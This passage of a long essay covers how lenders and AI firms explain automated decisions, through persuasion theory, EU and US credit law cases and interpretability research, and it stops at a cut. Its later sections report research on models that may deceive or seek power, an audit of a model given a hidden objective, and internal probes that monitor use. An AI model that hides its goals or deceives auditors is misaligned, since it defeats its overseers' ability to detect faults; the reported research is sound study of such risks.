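Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, reject the view, held by some, that the ethical ideal for explanations is algorithmic recourse, meaning advice on how to reverse a decision. In their example, a bank refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. If the bank mentions only debt and income, the applicant learns what to do but not the main reason for the refusal. Applicants can't change their age, but learning that it was the main reason would reveal a policy they might be able to challenge.

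Advice can also shift responsibility to the person who receives it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a fire that spreads quickly through an apartment building because of flammable materials that violate safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed fountains there instead. A bank does something similar if it answers a complaint about an unfair rule with tips on how to satisfy that rule.

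A computer may be able to generate thousands of counterfactuals for one decision. A bank can search through them until it finds a reason that hides bias, and it can give one reason to the applicant and another to a regulator. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking. They compare the search to p-hacking, in which researchers keep adjusting their data collection or analysis until a result looks statistically significant.

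They would still allow advice, but they want providers to call it a recommendation rather than an explanation, and always to give the core reasons for the decision as well. The 65-year-old would then learn about both age and debt.

This proposal requires a way to tell core reasons from peripheral ones. Bordt and colleagues deny that a complicated model generally has a single true reason for a decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that several reasons can be true while some still weigh more than others. At the bank, however, the choice of reference dataset determined whether income or years in the job weighed more. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh concede that they have no finished method and that a provider could still search selectively under their approach. Their case is strongest when a bank's own analysis ranks age first but its letter leaves age out.

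### How far truthful evidence can persuade

Economists have worked out how much someone can gain by controlling another person's information without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both initially see a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge will convict if the chance of guilt is at least 50%, and the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which questions to ask witnesses, but must report the results in full. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

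The best design for the prosecutor always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for a share *q* of innocent defendants. After such a result, the judge calculates:

probability of guilt = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

The prosecutor wants *q* to be as large as possible without pushing this probability below 0.5. That requires 0.7*q* = 0.3, so *q* = 3/7, or about 43%. The chance of a conviction is then

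0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 innocent ones, so the judge convicts 60 people. The other 40 go free, and the judge can be certain they are innocent. The judge decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as by acquitting everyone without any investigation, so only the prosecutor has gained from the evidence.

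More generally, if the recipient starts with a belief *p* and accepts only once that belief reaches a higher threshold *t*, the sender can get the recipient to accept with probability *p*/*t*. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other kind of communication would let the sender persuade a rational recipient more often. People who take what they hear at face value may be easier to persuade.

*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) applies the model to loan advice. In the paper's example, a lender keeps its rule secret and benefits whenever an applicant pays off debt. Some applicants will get the loan only if they pay off debt. Others would be approved anyway or refused regardless, and applicants don't know which group they belong to.

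Suppose approval is worth 2,000 to an applicant, paying off the debt early costs 1,000, and there is a 30% chance that paying makes the difference. Their formula then gives the same 3/7 as in the courtroom. Here are the results for 100 such applicants:

| What the lender reveals | Applicants who pay off debt | Those for whom it makes the difference | Total net gain to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
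| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole rule | 30 | 30 | 30,000 |
| The advice that suits the lender best | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Harris and colleagues stress that the lender's advice never leaves applicants worse off on average. In this example, that is true compared with getting no information, but applicants would do much better if they knew the rule. The example ignores any other benefits of having less debt.

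Harris and colleagues also ran simulations with data on 9,282 home-equity borrowers, for whom they invented possible actions and costs. The lender always did at least as well with its best advice as with full disclosure or silence. The advantage of its best advice over these alternatives grew when applicants knew less about the model.

### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published models in 1981 that give recipients more reason for optimism. In these models, the sender already knows the facts and can withhold some of them but cannot lie. According to *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), the models show that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, nearly all of them will reveal it voluntarily.

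Suppose five banks know that 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of their customer records contain errors, and each can prove its figure. If they all stay silent, applicants will expect an error rate of 6%, the average, from each. The banks with 2% and 4% can improve their reputations by publishing. Applicants now expect an average of 8% from the three silent banks, so the bank with 6% publishes too. The average for the remaining two is 9%, so the bank with 8% also has a reason to publish. Even if the last bank stays silent, everyone can now work out that it has the highest error rate.

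The same reasoning could help an applicant who receives a refusal letter. If they knew that the bank considers years in the job, and noticed that the letter mentions only income, they might suspect that the bank had something to hide about the years. They could then ask for that entry and find the mistake.

But an omission isn't very suspicious in an explanation that has to be short. If the model uses 20 inputs and the letter mentions two, the bank probably left out most of the other 18 for innocent reasons, and the reader can't distinguish a dishonest omission from the rest.

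People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game, where senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback, which a loan applicant rarely gets. Erlei and colleagues note a similar pattern in food labelling, where makers of healthier products volunteer information that makers of less healthy ones often withhold. They expect AI companies to highlight favourable test results and say less about limitations.

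In their own experiment, Erlei and colleagues gave people tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and let them delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Without information about quality, people delegated too often when poor systems were common and too rarely when they were scarce. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved results enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it helped less when most systems were poor. Even when participants could see both accuracy and data quality, they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

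So partial information can be quite useful. But the researchers chose which score to show, and they applied the same rule to every system. A seller that picked a different flattering score for each product would make comparison much harder.

### Which assumptions hold for AI explanations

Neither model fits a refusal letter exactly.

| Assumption | Model | At a bank |
|---|---|---|
| The provider fixes its method in advance and reports the result honestly | Persuasion | Possible, but an applicant can't tell whether the bank tried several methods first |
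| The recipient knows the method | Persuasion | Unlikely if the letter gives only the result |
| The recipient can verify what the provider reports | Disclosure | Not without access to the model |
| The recipient knows what the provider could have reported | Disclosure | Unlikely, since applicants may not know which inputs the model uses |
| Reporting more costs nothing | Disclosure | No, because of gaming, trade secrets and the reader's limited attention |
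| The recipient draws rational conclusions | Both | Often not, especially without feedback |

The conditions that would penalize an explainer for leaving out reasons are thus mostly absent. A bank can have more influence over an applicant than the prosecutor has over the judge in the persuasion model, because the judge knows how the prosecutor gathered the evidence, while the applicant doesn't know how the bank chose its reason.

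Stronger scepticism would help with only part of the problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a sender who can conceal a result but can't fake one, and whose recipient knows what investigation took place. The outcomes don't change, so the prosecutor still gets convictions in 60% of cases. A sceptical judge can infer a hidden result but can't recover evidence that the prosecutor chose never to collect. Similarly, scepticism can't reveal how a bank's model treats women if the bank never tested for it.

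### Proposed remedies

The bank could report both counterfactuals and let the applicant choose between them. It could also offer an interactive tool that lets people change inputs and see how the decision changes. Credit Karma, a consumer finance company, already has a simulator for credit scores. With such a tool, the applicant could have entered an income of 50,000 with zero years in the job and seen the refusal before resigning.

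Barocas and colleagues warn that rich answers may let outsiders reconstruct the model. For this bank, two counterfactuals are enough. Someone who knows that the score is a weighted sum can see that 20,000 of income does the same work as two years in the job, so each year is worth 10,000. Since an income of 50,000 with one year is just enough, the rule must be

income in thousands + 10 × years in the job ≥ 60.

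Reconstructing a weighted sum of 20 inputs would usually take about 20 such borderline cases. Ten refused applicants might have enough between them if each got two counterfactuals. Harris and colleagues recognise a similar risk in their own scheme if applicants share their recommendations. A neural network would normally take far more cases, but an unlimited interactive tool could supply them. The objection is therefore serious for unlimited tools, but it is a weak reason to refuse someone a second counterfactual from a complex model. A bank could also limit how many changes each person may test.

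Sullivan and Kasirzadeh worry instead that interactive exploration lets companies and users flip through candidate explanations until they find one they like. They want providers to register their methods and assumptions in advance and stick to them, even when the result displeases the recipient. This would restrain a bank searching for a flattering reason. Their worry is a weaker argument against letting applicants test how a job change might affect the decision, and they accept that exploration may be useful for finding advice.

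Barocas and colleagues want lenders, at the very least, to disclose how they generate explanations. An applicant who learned that the bank always reports the change in income that would have secured the loan could then ask about other inputs. But disclosing the method doesn't remove the lender's advantage. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and Harris and colleagues' lender announces its advice policy before it trains its model. The prosecutor and the lender still gain. Disclosure does let a rational recipient discount the message, which limits how much the sender can influence the recipient's decision.

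A stricter rule would require full explanations. The economic model in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2022) suggests that this could leave both firms and consumers worse off, and that voluntary explanation often works well because firms can charge more for explainable products. This reasoning fits products that people choose and pay for better than it fits the situation of refused applicants, who have bought nothing and may want an explanation so they can complain.

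Barocas and colleagues also call for research on what people do with explanations. Lenders could record which steps earlier applicants took before getting a loan and base their advice on those steps. The records might show that applicants who changed jobs to raise their income often failed.

Finally, the law could impose a fiduciary duty, a duty of loyalty like the one lawyers owe their clients. The bank would have to explain in the applicant's best interest, and so mention the 7% loan even if it earned more from the one at 12%. Barocas and colleagues see this as a way to ease the autonomy paradox, since people could more safely share personal details with a lender that must not use those details for its own gain. The duty would be hard to enforce, because an applicant would have to show what better advice the bank could have given, which requires access to the model.

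## How the law divides control over explanations

Lenders usually owe applicants no duty of loyalty, but the law already takes some decisions about explanations away from them. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people rights over automated decisions about them since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. In *State v. Loomis*, the best-known American case on a secret sentencing algorithm, the court let the vendor keep its method secret.

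| Rule | Who must explain, and to whom | Who chooses the content | Who can withhold it | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation behind an automated decision, to the decision subject | The organisation, within limits set by the courts | A regulator or court decides on any claim of secrecy | Data protection authority or court |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer, to the deployer | The developer, working from a list in the Act | The developer, for anything not on the list | National supervisor |
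| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to the decision subject | The deployer | The deployer, where EU or national law makes an exception | National supervisor or court |
| US credit law | The lender, to the applicant | The lender | The lender can keep its formula secret, but not its main reasons | Courts and federal regulators |
| Sentencing after *Loomis* | Nobody has to explain how the score came about | The vendor | The vendor | Courts that have not seen the method |

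### The GDPR before 2025

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may make them if a contract requires it, if a law allows it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, and lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

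Credit scoring had a further gap, because one company calculates the score and another refuses the customer. In Germany, according to Blasek (2025), the bank did not explain the logic because it had made no automated decision of its own, and the credit bureau offered only general information about scoring. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2014, under an older law, that a bureau's interest in keeping its formula, weights and comparison groups secret outweighed the customer's interest in transparency.

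In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. The company that knows how the score was calculated therefore has to explain it.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too poor. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused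 it from telling her more than it already had.

The firm had told her that she had very good credit and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Vienna's administrative court said this account plainly contradicted the conclusion the phone operator drew from the actual rating, so it was very probably untrue (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

In October 2019, a federal court ruled against the firm. The ruling became final, but the firm sent CK nothing more. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, and the city refused because it thought the firm had done enough. CK challenged that refusal before the Vienna court, which then had to spell out what the firm owed her. It appointed a university professor as its expert, who thought CK should receive at least:

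- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the firm had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value.

The intervals would show CK how close she was to a different result. If the bank in the running example counted only completed years, an applicant who had been in the job for 23 months would learn that one more month would have added 10 points.

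The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could then have tested whether the formula was genuine. Suppose the bank's list included someone who scored 55 with an income of 40,000 and three years in the job. The formula gives that person 70, so either the formula or the list must be wrong. The Vienna court agreed that CK could verify the firm's account only with the information the expert had specified, and asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled her to it.

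### Why an algorithm alone is not an explanation

The Court of Justice read Article 15(1)(h) as "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it produced. It based this reading on the wording, context and purpose of the right. In automated decisions, the right's main purpose is to let people state their view and contest the outcome, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form.

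A complex formula on its own fails this standard, and so does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must still explain its system, however complex it is. The standard protects people like CK from receiving mathematics they can't follow instead of an explanation. But it also means that this right does not automatically include the formula, which the expert had considered essential. The bank's rule is simple, so a letter that stated it in a sentence and applied it to the applicant would probably be enough.

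The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, and the Court didn't say which counterfactual a company must choose, so the bank could still mention only income. A separate part of Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data so that they can check it. The copy could reveal the wrong entry, but only to an applicant who asked for it and spotted the mistake.

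The word "actually" in the Court's standard matters most for CK. If the firm's real assessment differed from the one it described to her, it must explain how it reached the real one, and a plausible account of some other calculation is not enough.

### From the company's secret to the court's decision

Under an EU directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or easily accessible in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when that access would endanger a company's trade secret. A company that could show such a danger had little reason to expect anyone to weigh the danger against the customer's interests.

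The Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not decide the outcome in advance like this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person sees. The GDPR's preamble says this weighing should not leave the person with no information.

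An authority could also check the formula against the expert's list of other people's scores without showing the list to CK. She would then depend on how well the authority did its work, which may require expertise it lacks, as the Vienna court itself had needed a professor's help. The procedure is also slow. More than five years passed between the federal court's ruling and the judgment from Luxembourg, which only interpreted the law and left the Vienna court to decide CK's case. Few people would pursue a contract worth 10 euros a month for that long.

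### How courts and regulators have applied the ruling

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the industry within two weeks. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, that the information must concern the individual's own case, and that it could fine companies that failed to comply. According to datenschutz notizen (2025), the Austrian statute still contains the exclusion for trade secrets, but courts and authorities may no longer apply it.

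In September 2025, the authority found that another credit bureau had broken Article 22 by automatically calculating a person's risk score and passing it on. The decision, published by the privacy organisation noyb (2025), also found that the bureau had failed to tell the person that it was making automated decisions or how they worked.

A German case shows that letting a regulator decide what must be explained does not always help the customer. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a man applied for a loan of 5,000 euros in 2018. SCHUFA gave him a score of 85.96%, which the bank treated as a sign of "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. In 2020, the regulator in the state of Hesse accepted that SCHUFA need not explain the weights. In November 2025, a court in Wiesbaden ruled that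 the regulator had to act, but allowed an appeal. Under the ruling, SCHUFA must say which data it used, rank the factors by their influence on the score, and explain how changes in the data would alter it. SCHUFA can keep its formula and comparison groups secret.

The order to rank the factors gives the customer much more information than a general description of scoring. But a factor's rank can depend on whom the customer is compared with, as it did when the bank's main reason changed from income to years in the job. PPC Land mentions no rule about that comparison, so SCHUFA may still be able to choose whom to compare the customer with.

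SCHUFA had meanwhile announced a simpler score that uses 12 factors instead of more than 250 and lets people add up the published points themselves. PwC Legal lists explainability among its guiding principles. The Wiesbaden court took the announcement as evidence against SCHUFA, since a company that plans to publish its next score has a weak case for keeping the old one secret. A readable score also leaves SCHUFA much less freedom to choose what to report than a better explanation of an opaque score would.

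In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), limited who can claim an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court thought he had a right to an explanation because such scores usually decide how a shop treats its customers. The higher court overturned that ruling because the right exists only if someone used the score to make a concrete decision that seriously affected the person, which the lower court had not established.

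This is reasonable for scores that nobody acts on. But people don't always know that a company has made a decision about them. A customer of an online shop, for example, may never learn that the shop would have offered other people payment by invoice. German regional courts have been more generous. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a ruling in Bayreuth that presumed the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and one in Leipzig that considered an abstract risk sufficient.

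On the same day in June, the Austrian court held that general economic statistics used to calculate a score are not the customer's personal data, so the bureau doesn't have to hand them over under the ordinary right of access. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules* (2026) points out that the court left open whether the right to an explanation covers these statistics. The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

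### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation depends on whether the decision was automated. If a loan officer looks at a credit score and really makes the decision, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The AI Act covers many such cases. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, and to provide instructions that cover its accuracy, limits and known risks. A bank that buys a scoring system could therefore learn a lot about it without its applicants learning anything.

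Article 86 gives applicants their own right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies to a decision that is based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and, in that person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't define "main elements", so the bank initially decides what they are. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure and allows exceptions in EU or national law. It applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so fully automated refusals will mostly remain under the GDPR.

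### When the two articles apply

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), it kept the general August date but moved the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) does not change the wording of Articles 13 or 86.

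When each article applies therefore depends on its place in the Act. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). Article 13 is in Section 2 of that chapter, so it will apply from December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the delay doesn't cover, so it has applied since 2 August 2026.

For 16 months, a bank must explain the system's role to applicants who ask, but its supplier doesn't yet have to give the bank the information needed to do so. A bank that didn't secure this information by contract may have little to say. The deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them, which is in Section 3, is also delayed, so applicants may not know that there is anything to ask about.

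A bank could also argue that Article 86 has no effect yet. The rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in Section 1, so on a strict reading, perhaps no system counts as high-risk under that annex before December 2027. Against this, Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and the legislators could have delayed it but didn't. This counterargument seems stronger, because the bank's reading would leave Article 86 in force with nothing to apply to. However, systems already in use before the new date generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, and banks may claim that this exempts them from Article 86 too.

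The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet appointed supervisors, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026). The Commission estimated that changing the timeline would save businesses between 68 and 204 million euros. Business groups wanted more time, while civil society organisations and the European consumer organisation BEUC objected.

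Someone who thinks a deployer has broken the Act can complain to a national supervisor, which for a bank is normally the financial regulator. The amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to provide access to some systems and explain them. This power mainly covers systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, with an exception for financial institutions.

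### Principal reasons in US credit law

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives lenders 30 days after receiving a complete application to send either the reasons or a notice that the applicant can ask for them. The lender must give the principal reasons, and can't simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a certain score. The applicant doesn't have to show that a computer made the decision alone, an issue that has divided courts in Austria and Germany.

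The official commentary on Regulation B otherwise gives lenders plenty of freedom. It advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The commentary also allows various methods of choosing the reasons and describes two. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Under either method, the factors with the largest shortfalls become the principal reasons.

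Suppose people who barely pass at the bank have an average income of 32,000 and three years in the job, which gives them an average score of 62.

| Comparison group | Shortfall for income | Shortfall for years in the job | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (50 and 20 points) | 50 − 30 = 20 | 20 − 10 = 10 | Income |
| Those who only just passed (32 and 30 points) | 32 − 30 = 2 | 30 − 10 = 20 | Years in the job |

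Both letters would comply. With 20 factors instead of two, the choice of method could determine whether years in the job appeared in the letter at all. The regulator could have required one method or both, but left the choice to lenders.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for these rules, said in a circular that a lender may not use a model so opaque that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular in 2023, the CFPB added that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on its sample form if the real reason is something else, such as where a customer shops.

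The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Lenders must give reasons whether or not the circulars survive, because that duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpret. Guidance does affect how closely a regulator watches lenders. An applicant can sue without the regulator's help, but would need some evidence that the stated reasons were false, and the lender holds most of that evidence.

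### A secret score in a criminal sentence

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The scores put Loomis at high risk, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

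Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and didn't disclose how it weighted the factors. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process because he couldn't challenge the score's scientific validity. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information used for the score, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

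But Loomis's objection was about the method, and accurate answers to a questionnaire don't show whether the program weighs them sensibly. The judges didn't know how it weighed them. One of them, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

The court did bar judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required any report that includes a score to carry written warnings, for example that the vendor keeps the method secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether the program rates minority offenders as high-risk too often. But the vendor could still keep its method from both the defendant and the judges. Under the later European ruling on credit scores, a company that claims secrecy has to show the information to an authority or court. That ruling interprets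 the GDPR, which does not govern criminal courts, so it would not apply to a European version of Loomis's case.

### The motives in the texts

The Court of Justice reads the GDPR's right to an explanation as mainly a way to help people contest decisions. It rejected bare formulas because people can't use them to do that. If the purpose had been only to reassure customers, a simple, friendly account might have been enough, even if it didn't help anyone object.

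The US Congress wanted to make discrimination harder to hide. In its report on the 1976 amendments, a Senate committee also expected that reasons would teach applicants how to improve their standing and let them correct a lender's mistakes. Lenders don't have to explain in a notice how a factor counted, and that rule helps more with exposing discrimination and correcting mistakes than with teaching applicants how to improve. An applicant given the reason "length of employment" might well find an incorrect entry, but wouldn't learn how much longer to wait.

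One purpose of the AI Act is to promote the "uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", according to Article 1 as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). Another is to protect fundamental rights. Article 13 is about deployers using a system properly, which is close to calibrated trust. The warnings that the Wisconsin court ordered have a similar function, since they guide judges on how far to rely on a score but don't help defendants dispute it.

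Article 86 has a different purpose from Article 13. According to the Act's preamble, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. That would support reading "main elements" as the Court of Justice read "meaningful information", to mean whatever a person needs in order to object. A bank that wanted to say less could cite Article 1's aim of promoting the uptake of AI, and the fact that Article 86, unlike the GDPR, doesn't itself include a right to contest the decision.

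## What AI companies explain about their most capable models

A bank that uses a large language model to read loan applications may understand the model no better than the applicants do, because another company built it and runs it on its own computers. The bank only sends in text and gets text back, so it needs information about the model from that company before it can explain the model's part in a refusal.

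A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make most of the leading models. They publish research on what happens inside the models, show customers some version of the models' reasoning, and issue reports about the risks. They mostly decide for themselves what outsiders get to read, though California and New York have begun to limit that freedom.

### Why people want to look inside

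In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei makes the safety case for studying the insides of models. Training may unintentionally leave a model with a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and engineers can't rule this out by looking at the model's billions of numbers. Asking the model is a poor test because a deceptive model would lie. Amodei wants something like a brain scan that finds such faults before release, and Anthropic aims to reliably detect most problems this way by 2027.

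The results of such a scan would go to Anthropic's own engineers. The public would benefit if the engineers found and repaired a fault, but would see the results only if the company published them.

The essay also gives a commercial reason: Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it a competitive advantage in industries that need explanations or limits on errors. Some firms avoid large models for high-stakes work because they can't set limits on the models' errors, and Amodei calls opacity a legal barrier in mortgage lending, where lenders have to explain their decisions. In mortgage lending, Anthropic's customer would be the lender, who might be content with an explanation that satisfies a regulator, but the applicant needs one that reveals mistakes.

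Companies can also monitor how people use a model by examining the model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that reads this activity and can flag, for example, a request for help with a weapon. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's work on probes. A probe's alert goes to the company and doesn't have to include a readable reason.

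Governments also want AI explained so that they can use it in defence and other work where lives are at stake. America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, notes that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a specific output, which makes the most advanced models hard to use in such work. The plan proposes a research programme under DARPA, the agency behind the earlier explainable AI programme, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. An army that wants to know when a model will fail is seeking calibrated trust, and it has no obvious reason to share what it learns with the people the model affects.

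### Doubts about what the research can deliver

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can compress such a large model into an explanation people could understand. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which scientists study through large-scale patterns rather than by tracking each molecule. They would rather look for broad properties of a model, such as whether it represents a statement as true, than analyze its parts one by one.

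Some doubts about interpretability come from researchers in the field. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a popular method for finding concepts inside models was worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and they gave the method lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads that research, argued the same year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability tools miss too much to prove a model safe. He still wants them used as one safeguard among several, because other tests also have gaps.

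Amodei accepts that a gap remains between theory and practical use, but argues that every advance helps engineers find more faults. The best evidence in the essay is an exercise in which one group at Anthropic gave a model a hidden flaw and other groups tried to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. Three of the four teams succeeded, using interpretability as well as other methods such as searching the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed.

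The exercise suggests that people with full access to a model have a much better chance of finding a hidden fault than its customers. But it involved only four teams and an artificial flaw, so it provides little evidence of how often the tools would work on a real model. It also doesn't show how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the model.

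### From an internal finding to a public explanation

Research on a model's internals starts with its weights, the numbers set during training. If the model is closed, only the company and the people it gives access to can use its weights.

While a language model reads a text, its activity at each point is a long list of numbers. Single neurons mostly respond to a jumble of unrelated things because the model stores more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. The method that Google's team gave up on, the sparse autoencoder, tries to separate the concepts. It describes the activity as a sum of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. In slightly simplified form, it looks for features that

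minimise |x − (f_1 d_1 + … + f_k d_k)|² + λ (f_1 + … + f_k)

on average over a large collection of text.

- x is the model's activity at one point in the text.
- k is the number of features.
- d_1 to d_k are the directions of the features, each of length 1.
- f_1 to f_k measure how active each feature is at that point, and can't be negative.
- λ is the penalty for activity, which favours descriptions that use few features.

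Researchers choose k, λ, the text and the part of the model to study. Suppose the bank's language model had only two neurons, and both had an activity of 2 while it read an application. With two features, "debt" along the first neuron and "court" along the second, each feature has a value of 2, and the total is 4. If the researchers allow a third feature, "bankruptcy", that points halfway between them, it can reproduce the same activity alone with a value of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, so the penalty favours it.

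Both descriptions match the activity exactly. An applicant who has a debt and once took a landlord to court would want to know which to believe, but the answer depends on how many features the researchers allowed, and also on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) repeated the training on one open model with different random starting numbers, and only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

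Even the number of features discovered is open to interpretation. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes that research. The largest autoencoder had room for 34 million features, but about 65% of them never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (short pieces of text), which leaves around 12 million that did. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

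#### Labelling the features

To name a feature, somebody has to read the passages that activate it and decide what they have in common. Labelling 30 million features at a minute each would take one person about 250 years of full-time work, so companies use another AI model for most of the labelling.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 paper by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, showed how to score such labels. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in an older model, GPT-2, and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used only this description to predict the neuron's activity on other passages, and the researchers scored the prediction against the real activity, with 1 as a perfect match. Of roughly 300,000 neurons, a little over 1,000 got descriptions that scored at least 0.8. These were single neurons, which are harder to label than features.

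A high score shows that a label predicts when the feature is active, but several labels may predict this about equally well. If a feature responds to late payments, missed rent and court fines, one labeller might call it "financial hardship" and another "unreliable people". Publishing the first label would make a company's model look better than publishing the second.

#### Choosing what to show

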